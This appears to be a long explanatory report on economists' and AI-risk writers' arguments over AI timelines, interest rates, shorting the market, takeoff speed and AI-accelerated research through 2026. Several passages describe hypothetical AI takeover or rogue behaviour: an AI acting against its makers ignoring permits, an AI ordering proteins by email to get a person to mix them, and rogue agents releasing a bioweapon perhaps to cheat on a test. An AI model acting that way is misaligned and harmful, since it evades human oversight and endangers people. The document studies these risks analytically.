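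Chow and his co-authors built a model that allows for uncertainty. They used a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which gives transformative AI a 2 percent chance each year until 2030 and a higher chance after that. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone and growth of 30 percent a year if it did not. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if nobody ever built such an AI. The actual rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to the rate at the time, and the same chance by 2027 would add 13.

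They concluded that either AI was further away than many people thought or investors were making an enormous mistake.

A low interest rate may be evidence against AGI arriving within ten years, but it is almost no evidence against the view that AGI will be lethal whenever it comes. When Chow and his co-authors raised the chance that AI would be unaligned from 0 to 100 percent, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because people have less reason to save whether they expect to die or to become much richer.

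The evidence is also better for growth than for extinction. In data from four countries, high real rates tended to come before faster growth, though the periods overlap and there were no formal tests. For extinction, the only evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors can estimate the probability of human extinction.

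*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made the same argument more strongly, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year, so it cannot rule out AGI in 2040. The paper also cites the 30-year rate of 1.6 percent, which is much more relevant.

### Who would correct the price?

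Prices are usually informative because anyone who spots a mistake can make money from it, as when a trader who knows that a company will pay a large dividend buys its shares and waits. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone can profit from betting against bonds only if other investors come to agree with him while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise he has tied up his savings until they are useless. He would do better to spend more now, but no single person can spend enough to move the world's interest rate.

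A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by the same three economists, added that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent. If so, investors may price companies very well and still ignore this risk.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that traders would have no chance to profit only if a "foom," or sudden AI takeoff, happened overnight and investors did not expect it until then. They estimated that a rise of 3 percentage points in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion, so anyone who foresaw the rise could make a large profit. Christiano had publicly said he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Chow and colleagues also pointed out that a pessimist can benefit from borrowing money and spending it today, for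 instance on AI safety research, even if nobody else notices the danger.

Their formula also treats everyone alike. Someone who expects AI to make the economy rich but take her job has reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a case in which how much AI labor each person controls depends on their wealth when AI arrives. Interest rates then depend partly on how hard people compete for wealth beforehand.

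### The tests on bond yields

The formula predicts that yields on long-term bonds will rise if news about AI makes transformation seem closer. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields instead fell around major releases of AI models, typically by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) for releases in 2023 and 2024.

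This is much harder to interpret. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi took it to show that investors had come to expect less growth, less existential risk, or both. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), and answered the title's question with one word, "No".

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell, but mostly around releases that users of a public forecasting site took as good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi now say that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI", which is close to the opposite of their earlier "No", although the basic finding is the same. The new evidence suggests that investors respond to AI progress,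 but yields move in the opposite direction from the one the simple formula predicts.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that lower yields must mean lower hopes for growth. The fall in yields may also depend on which model releases one counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirmed the fall for the leading laboratories' models, with effects adding up to about 1.5 percentage points. But yields typically rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The total for both kinds of release was hard to distinguish from zero. So neither side can reliably infer from these tests how likely investors think doom is.

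### Cowen's challenge to sell short

Cowen has always been less fond of public bets than Caplan. He once lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment. According to a reader's comment under a post by Caplan (2016), Cowen complained that the end of a bet becomes about the bettors' relative status. He thinks investments are more revealing than bets.

In October 2024, he asked why people who expect an AI catastrophe are not "short the market". A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if she can buy them back at a lower price. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen wrote that he had never met an effective altruist who understood finance as well as effective altruists understand other subjects. He listed ten answers he kept hearing and called them "first-order wrong", leaving readers to work out most of the mistakes for themselves. His other posts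 supply several of the missing rebuttals:

| Answer Cowen rejected | His objection |
|---|---|
| Why should I have to gamble? | For someone who expects a disaster, this is a hedge. |
| I made a lot of money from Nvidia shares. | Shares can earn a normal return even if you are totally wrong about doom. |
| I don't know how to short the market. | An AI can guide you. |
| I can't collect if the end comes suddenly. | Most bad scenarios have earlier stages in which prices would fall. |
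| I don't know when the end will come. | Spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year and treat it as insurance. |
| What would I need the money for? | You could relieve suffering in Somalia in the years that are left. |

He also rejected the objection that stock prices had not predicted Hitler and the Second World War, but did not explain why. The objection deserved a reply, because it gives a reason to doubt that investors see catastrophes coming at all.

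In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen wrote that several worried people at a conference in Berkeley had told him the end would come as a complete surprise because AGI would be so good at deception. He replied that if market prices never fall beforehand, neither time nor events will persuade investors that the worriers are right, so people who spend their lives trying to persuade others are predicting that they will fail.

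Investors could become convinced that AI is dangerous and still hold shares. If they expect AI companies to make huge profits for ten years before anything goes wrong, the shares may be worth owning until then. The journalist Tom Chivers made a similar point in 2026. He thought shorting was a terrible idea because his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously. In the less likely case where AI killed everyone, he thought shorting would be pointless.

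Cowen answered him that August in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He recommended buying "out of the money" put options and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a severe crash. This strategy deals with half of Chivers's objection, because during a boom the buyer loses only the price of the options. Buying new options every year also protects against a crash that follows a boom. The strategy doesn't help if there is no crash before the world ends.

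Puts also cost money every year. To take invented numbers, suppose they pay 20 times their price in a crash, and ordinary crashes have a 4 percent chance each year. A buyer gets back 80 cents per dollar on average, so she breaks even only if AI adds at least one percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of doom in the next ten years, the yearly risk is about 3.5 percent. Assuming all the extra crashes come on the way to doom, she breaks even only if at least 29 percent of the paths to doom include a crash that leaves time to spend the winnings. Yudkowsky's foom has no such crash, while Christiano's gradual scenario might have several. Two people with the same P(doom) can therefore reasonably disagree about Cowen's advice.

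The blog Model Thinking tried to settle the question by modelling a portfolio of bonds, AI shares and other shares. According to the extract in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), the best mix doesn't depend on how heavily an investor discounts the future, so a high P(doom) is a reason to spend more but not to hold fewer shares. This result assumes that each asset's average return and risk stay constant. Cowen's main argument is that they would change, because prices should start to fall as the danger becomes visible.

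On Strange Loop Canon, a blog that often covers finance and AI, the author first sided with Cowen, then moved partway towards Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz. He had thought they were wrong to say that nobody can bet on a sudden end. He came to agree that someone who can predict neither the path nor the date has very little to bet on, and noted that an investor who bets too early can go broke before others catch up. He thought someone with a few million dollars might persuade a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note", but that it would be complicated and expensive. He still complained that a prediction of catastrophe with no warning signs is unfalsifiable.

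Cowen was not persuaded, and suggested that people who won't buy the puts know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Caplan made a similar accusation about debt in his post on the Colburn bet. He said he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thought doomers would do so if they took their own view seriously.

Debt is the better test because the borrower gets the money before anything happens and doesn't need a crash. How much she should borrow depends on how likely she thinks doom is. A 30 percent chance within ten years justifies paying about 3.6 percentage points more in yearly interest than she otherwise would, too little to make most unsecured loans attractive. A 95 percent chance justifies about 35 points more. Caplan's accusation is therefore fair against people who are nearly certain the end will come soon,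 if anyone will lend to them, but weak against someone with a P(doom) like Alexander's.

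## Takeoff and growth forecasts against the record to 2026

Caplan's bets on economic growth will take years to settle, but parts of the 2008 takeoff debate can already be checked. Hanson expected rival projects to stay close together because their discoveries leak. Yudkowsky expected a single self-improving AI to pull far ahead of everyone else.

### The lead and the leaks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts models, not companies, so some of these changes may be between models from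 the same company.

Users can hardly tell the leading models apart. People compare two answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 percent of the votes.

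Other developers are not far behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The economist Brad DeLong, whose estimates of past output Hanson used in 1998, took the leader's shrinking advantage as a sign that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business, though he acknowledged in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that the index might be the wrong measure.

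Hanson's theory fits this record well, but Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once an AI can improve itself. The short lags also don't prove that discoveries leak, because rivals with similar hardware may be making the same discoveries independently.

A four-month lag could matter much more if progress sped up. A project with a four-month lead has 1.26 times its rival's ability if ability doubles every year, and 16 times if it doubles every month. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released by early November.

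Anthropic clearly thinks its discoveries would help others. That November it removed a lot of material from an outside report on its research, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving its progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The statement counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AI projects have too little in common to use each other's improvements. It gives some support to his 2011 argument that a determined organisation can keep its discoveries secret, though nobody outside Anthropic knows for how long.

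### Architecture, data and scale

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about content and design. Today's leading systems are large neural networks with broadly similar designs. They learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing, then practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Their basic design is simple, as Yudkowsky expected, but most of the knowledge in them came from other people, as Hanson expected. Nobody had to enter that knowledge by hand, as Lenat's team did for Cyc, or develop a theory of intelligence first.

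Both men gave too little weight to scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the sources of AI progress. The computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. One estimate is that better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore supplied somewhat more than half of the combined growth.

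The contributions of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate, because researchers usually attribute to better algorithms whatever progress the extra hardware doesn't explain. Some of those algorithms also help mainly at large scale, so they would have been much less useful without the hardware. One researcher quoted by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

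They also cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. This looks more like Hanson's thousands of small insights than Yudkowsky's handful of large ones, although a company could run thousands of experiments in search of one large insight.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. He told Richard Ngo in a written conversation that month that he had focused on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson's objections, and had missed that those objections could fail earlier and "in a more boring way", when companies used far more computing power and got far better systems.

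Yudkowsky didn't think this refuted his argument. He said he had always presented self-improvement as the way an AGI would go far beyond people, not as the way AI would reach human level. Ngo replied that the argument also had to assume that nothing else would make it much less relevant. He said that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding the risk.

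Ngo's point matters for locality because scaling takes more hardware than a team in a basement could afford, and it has produced several companies with similar systems instead of one small project far ahead of everyone else. A foom could still happen, but the project that started it would already have strong rivals.

### Emulations

Hanson guessed that brain emulations would be the first machines to match people, which now looks very unlikely. Language models already write software and prove theorems, while nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and even a complete map of its connections would not be a working emulation.

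The period in which Hanson expected ems to arrive, 2028 to 2068, has not started. But if other AI systems do most work by then, ems will not have the economic effects he described, because they would compete with cheaper machines instead of human workers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet design its own successor. In September it published a better measure, based on internal messages and work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area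 measured. The company said it had not, at that point, found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

Two months later, METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, came close to finding one after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup.

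Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's reasons for caution. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

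Public models don't show the same speedup. Epoch AI found that progress on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, roughly when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. According to Epoch, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic could have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, which would not speed up the whole frontier. But METR also counted unreleased models, which Epoch could not test.

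In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that those models made the acceleration hard to deny. He was surprised mainly that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, had argued the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog that September. He relied on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80 percent reliability on tasks of about 15 minutes, while standard tests suggested that a comparable model could manage tasks of about four hours. Naam concluded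 that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's data and METR's are compatible, because an AI assistant can be very useful without being able to work alone. Both datasets also predate or exclude some of the newest models. OpenAI's records ran only to July, and METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more at Anthropic.

The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI makes 46 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only 1.7 times as fast, close to the part of the speedup that METR attributed to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%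 of its own code* describes one bottleneck, the need for people to review Claude's code.

### Is the loop strong enough?

AI can speed up AI research without starting a chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the effect would have to be. Their condition is

r × u × c > 1

Here *r* is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so they set *r* at 1. *c* measures how much better algorithms raise a model's score. They estimate it at about 6.5, so a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to the ECI. The remaining term, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

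Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for *u*. As a rough check, they noted that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. If AI went from giving no help to giving a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, *k* would then be roughly 0.6, too low for a chain reaction.

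They thought the fourfold figure was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that the public could not tell what Anthropic meant by it or how carefully it had asked. METR had also surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The answer changes a lot with the figure one chooses:

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
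|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| About 10 times | 15% | Already strong enough |

The first two rows overlap with Naam's range of 5 to 10. People may therefore disagree about whether self-improvement is close partly because they differ in how much they trust employees' reports of their own productivity.

These are averages, and *u* is probably rising. The 12-fold gain in the November report was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled, and the newer model scored no more than about five points higher, the recent gains passed the threshold. But the polls measured individual productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort.

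According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast without being self-amplifying. People may therefore not be able to tell when AI crosses that threshold. METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, and someone may have crossed it despite Epoch's straight line.

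Crossing it might also cause only a brief acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which AI can improve at most twofold. A longer acceleration would need AI to keep finding improvements elsewhere, and might also need more chips and experiments. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, is more optimistic that AI will keep finding improvements. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He argued that in both fields a computer can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times.

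Speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation is twice as capable but takes at least a month to build, ability can rise at most about 4,000-fold in a year. Such a limit would rule out the infinite growth in Yudkowsky's simplest equations, but it would hardly rule out the danger he had in mind.

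### What only a takeoff could test

Some of the 2008 claims are conditional on an event that has not happened:

| Question | Record to November 2026 | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Does one project pull away? | Not so far | Whether one would after its AI no longer needed human researchers |
| Do gains spread? | Rivals usually catch up within months | Whether they could catch up with an AI that was improving itself |
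| Does general ability come from design or content? | From both, with far more computing power | Whether better design alone could take AI far beyond people |
| Do emulations come first? | Almost certainly not | How an economy of ems would work |
| Does AI speed up its own development? | Yes, though nobody knows by how much | Whether the speedup can sustain itself |

Hanson can point to years of close competition, and Yudkowsky can answer that none of it took place above his threshold. That answer protects his theory from the evidence, but it is also consistent with what he wrote in 2008. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, warned that an extreme takeoff may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Its report *When AI Builds AI* argued for better access to the companies' data, which outsiders get mostly when companies choose to publish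 it.

### Half a percentage point a year

Even a rapid takeoff in AI research might have little effect on the economy for a while. In February 2026, after OpenAI had released a much better programming model within two months of its last one, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) suggested that after a few more rounds an update might take only a month. But Cowen had told Patel on his podcast in January 2025 that he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He thought this would transform the world over 30 or 40 years, though people would barely notice it in any one year.

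Cowen gave two main reasons. First, much of a modern economy consists of government, health care, education and other sectors that adopt new technology slowly. Second, when intelligence becomes plentiful, whatever is still scarce, such as energy, permits or people's willingness to change, limits growth more than before.

Mowshowitz replied that Cowen was treating AGI as one more useful tool in an economy that otherwise stays the same. He accepted that bottlenecks would slow things down, but thought systems able to do any intellectual work would be very good at getting around them. If he is right, past technologies are a poor guide, because none of them could look for new uses for itself. Cowen would answer that clever people already know how to build more houses and run better schools, but that this knowledge has not been enough to get it done.

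An extra half point of growth a year makes an economy about 10 percent larger after 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a similar rate of just under half a percent a year. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

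These figures are weak evidence about systems much better than today's. Smith doubts that smooth progress in AI will produce smooth growth. In his reading of economic history, a technology has little effect until it is useful enough to adopt, and then it quickly raises productivity in one part of the economy before the gain runs out. A small effect so far could therefore mean that AI has little to offer most firms, or that it isn't yet useful enough for them to reorganise their work around it.

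### If 70 percent of work becomes free

A simple calculation shows how strong a bottleneck can be. Suppose that producing a certain amount of output takes 100 hours of work and AI makes 70 of them free. The other 30 hours still need people. If everyone moves to that remaining work, the same workforce can produce 100/30, or 3.3 times as much. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of about 6 percent a year. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of the work free, output per worker rises at most

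1/(1 − a) times

| Share of work that becomes free | Largest rise in output per worker | Growth a year over 20 years | Growth a year over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 15% |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 6% | 27% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% | 58% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% | 151% |

Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point matches the first row, where AI makes only about a tenth of all work free in 20 years. The 70 percent case gives growth many times faster than his estimate, but on its own it falls short of the 7.2 percent a year that Karnofsky needs to win his bet with Caplan.

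The calculation could underestimate growth because it holds the share at 70 percent and assumes that people do the remaining work no faster than before, even though AI might invent better machines for them. It also keeps the mix of goods fixed, so nobody switches to goods that have become cheaper. But the estimate could be too high, because it assumes that every displaced worker can do and find one of the remaining jobs, and that there is enough land, energy and equipment to expand that work. The 20-year period is also an assumption. The 3.3-fold rise happens only once, and growth then stops unless AI takes over more of the work.

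The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, debated these assumptions in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Besiroglu thought AI able to do everything workers do could make growth many times faster, because an economy can build more AI workers as it gets richer, whereas people take two decades to raise. More workers also produce more ideas, which make the economy richer still.

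To illustrate the first part of his argument, suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 and earns its owner $50,000 a year after expenses. An owner who reinvests 30 percent of the earnings increases the workforce by 30 percent a year. The workforce can grow without limit as long as AI can do all the work and its value doesn't fall.

Clancy doubted that AI could automate every task. People have been automating work for well over a century, and growth in the richest countries has stayed fairly steady while the tasks not yet automated became a larger part of the economy. He expected that physical work, slow experiments, regulation and a preference for dealing with other people would leave some tasks to humans. If even 1 percent of the work is both essential and impossible to automate, the ceiling in the table applies again, though it is very high at 100 times present output.

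Hanson's 2008 growth forecast puts him closer to Besiroglu on this question. Economists who agree that one project is unlikely to take over the world can still disagree widely about growth.

### Slow growth and catastrophe

If Cowen is right about growth, people may have more time to prepare, and some accounts of AI risk become less likely. The gradual loss of control that Christiano described requires people to hand much of the economy to AI, which should make output rise quickly. But slow growth would not rule out a catastrophe.

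The abilities that make AI dangerous may not be the ones that raise output. Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, that leaves most of the economy unchanged. Such a system could be superhuman at breaking into computers while hospitals and schools hardly used it. Weapons can also be dangerous without making an economy grow. The Manhattan Project cost the United States well under 1 percent of its output a year.

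Some bottlenecks also apply only to those who follow the rules. A company must wait for permits to build a power station, but an AI acting against its makers would ignore that requirement. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the takeover comes before most businesses have had time to adopt the technology, so output could grow at its usual rate until then.

Physical bottlenecks would also slow a rebellious AI. *The Epoch Brief* summarises an argument by two Epoch AI researchers that predictions about technologies such as nanotechnology often rely entirely on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard the technologies are to build. If an AI needs years of experiments and a large industrial base before it can do without people, it faces some of the same delays as an ordinary company, and people have longer to notice what it is doing. Permits and slow hospitals would not give people that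 extra time, so an economist who relies on bottlenecks to dismiss the danger has to show that physical bottlenecks alone are large enough.

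## Whose position changed

Most of these writers now think AI can do more than they once expected. Far fewer have changed their estimate of the danger. Only Smith and Alexander clearly did, and they moved in opposite directions. A writer can separately change their views on what AI will be able to do, how soon, how likely a catastrophe is and what governments should do.

| Writer | Early statement | Later statement | What changed |
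|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | November 2008: less than a 1% chance that one hand-written AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful | July 2024: below 1% for a sudden takeover by one AI | Nothing in the estimate |
| Cowen | March 2023: extinction is a "distant possibility" | August 2026: AI "really won't be that bad after all" | His view of what AI can do |
| Caplan | 2017: hostile AI deserves a microscopic starting probability | 2026: bets again that the world will survive to 2030 | His view of what AI can do |
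| Smith | Early 2023: language models cannot yet threaten the human race | September 2026: AI could help to kill the whole species | His estimate of the danger, and his view on policy |
| Yudkowsky | December 2008: a fast takeoff goes badly unless the AI's makers can guarantee its goals | September 2025: if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies | His view on policy |
| Alexander | March 2023: 33% chance of extinction | June 2026: P(doom) of 20% | His estimate of the danger, and his view on policy |
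| Mowshowitz | 2017: AGI would by default wipe out all value in the universe | Late 2026: full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away | How soon he expects it |

### Cowen and the arrival of AGI

In 2022, Cowen avoided the subject of rogue AI because it made his head hurt. In April 2025, he wrote on his blog that he considered OpenAI's new o3 model AGI. Trying the model, rather than anything his critics wrote, led him to say this. A month later, he and Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, published an essay about how people could live meaningful lives once they were no longer the most capable thinkers.

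His forecast for the economy stayed the same. In January 2025 he expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a summary of a later talk in which he expected human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to raising growth from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, the same half point. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a New York conference in May 2026 that AI would change most jobs but would not cause mass unemployment. He thought Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners had more to lose than truck drivers.

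Cowen's most recent statement on the danger came in August 2026, when he suggested that, deep down, the worriers don't expect AI to be so bad, and added in Marginal Revolution, "Words to live by." That is closer to a forecast than the "radical agnosticism" he recommended in 2023, but he gave no probability either time, so readers can't tell whether his estimate fell. He still opposed slowing AI down. The Free Press introduced his March 2026 article with the warning that America's enemies would not put brakes on AI.

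Cowen's challenge to bet against the market has not changed the other side's position much either. In September 2026 the political writer Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that buying Nvidia had paid off. He predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied with this answer, which Cowen had already rejected two years earlier.

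Cowen dates AGI to 2025, when he judged from the quality of o3's answers that o3 was AGI. Alexander, who is much more afraid of AGI, gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034, but he defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

They also agree more than one might expect about how slowly businesses adopt new technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates a 50 percent chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and assumes AI will spread faster. He writes, half joking, that ten years is long enough to stop economists shouting at him about how hard adoption is. This is one of the few places where a rationalist plainly takes an argument from economists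 into account, though he doesn't name Cowen.

Alexander's median estimate of the gap between AGI and AI smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields is only four years, so he expects superhuman AI to exist before businesses have finished adopting less capable AI. Cowen sees slow adoption as a reason to expect gradual change, but Alexander thinks AI could become dangerous while adoption is still under way.

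### Smith's tenfold increase

Smith changed his mind about the danger more than anyone else. In early 2023 he argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves or teaching someone how to do it. In a post written around Christmas 2025, he was still "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He thought a mind able to control the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence was a better bet than genocide.

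On 13 February 2026, Smith wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its control, and readers asked what had happened. Part of his answer, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, was that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. He had always assumed that something would eventually replace humanity, but he wrote that coding agents had also made him much more worried about AI killing people. He had missed that code is a language like any other, so a model that can learn it can take actions as well as produce text.

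Smith explained the change in an interview that Shapira published as *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He expects AI to be first a chatbot, then a genie and then a god. A genie is very powerful and can work alone for a long time, but it has no goals of its own and does what its owner asks. Smith considers a genie more dangerous than a god because some owners will ask for terrible things. He mainly fears that an angry teenager will tell an AI agent to create a deadly virus. He is reassured when agents disobey, because a disobedient agent might not carry out a terrorist's orders and a small disaster would warn people before a large one.

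Smith ranks some other dangers lower. For example, AI might stop the software that runs farm machinery after people have forgotten how to write it. He thinks they could probably use another AI to fix it, since no company has had a monopoly even briefly. Hanson made much the same argument about rival projects in 2008.

The size of the increase depends on which outcomes are counted. In December 2025 Smith had put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and he later guessed that he would have said 1 percent for the collapse of civilisation. His new figure of about 10 percent covers either outcome, so the tenfold rise is mostly in the chance of collapse. When Shapira suggested 5 percent for an irreversible collapse, Smith said he didn't know enough to give a useful number.

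The 10 percent figure is also weakly grounded. Smith asked several AI models for an estimate. Their first answers were about 1.5 percent, and he kept raising new worries until they reached 10. He then looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' estimates clustered around zero and around 10 percent, and decided that people should act as though the second group was right. Someone who had pushed the same models toward lower estimates might have ended up below 1.5 percent.

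Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for seeing in 2023 that AI was moving towards agents. Smith said his opinion of Yudkowsky had gone down. He complained that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made him focus on hostile superintelligence when he should have been thinking about people with dangerous tools. He still thinks a hostile superintelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone.

Smith and Yudkowsky both fear something dangerous made in a laboratory with an AI's help. Smith's post quotes a passage from 2022 in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI ordering proteins by email and getting an unsuspecting person to mix them. Yudkowsky's AI does this for its own goals, whereas in Smith's main scenario the AI helps a human who wants the result.

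Smith moved a little further in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, published on Noahpinion on 14 September 2026. He now thought a swarm of rogue agents might release a biological weapon on its own, perhaps to cheat on a test. He also thought pacing AI development would probably help, whereas in the interview he had said he didn't know whether a pause was the right policy.

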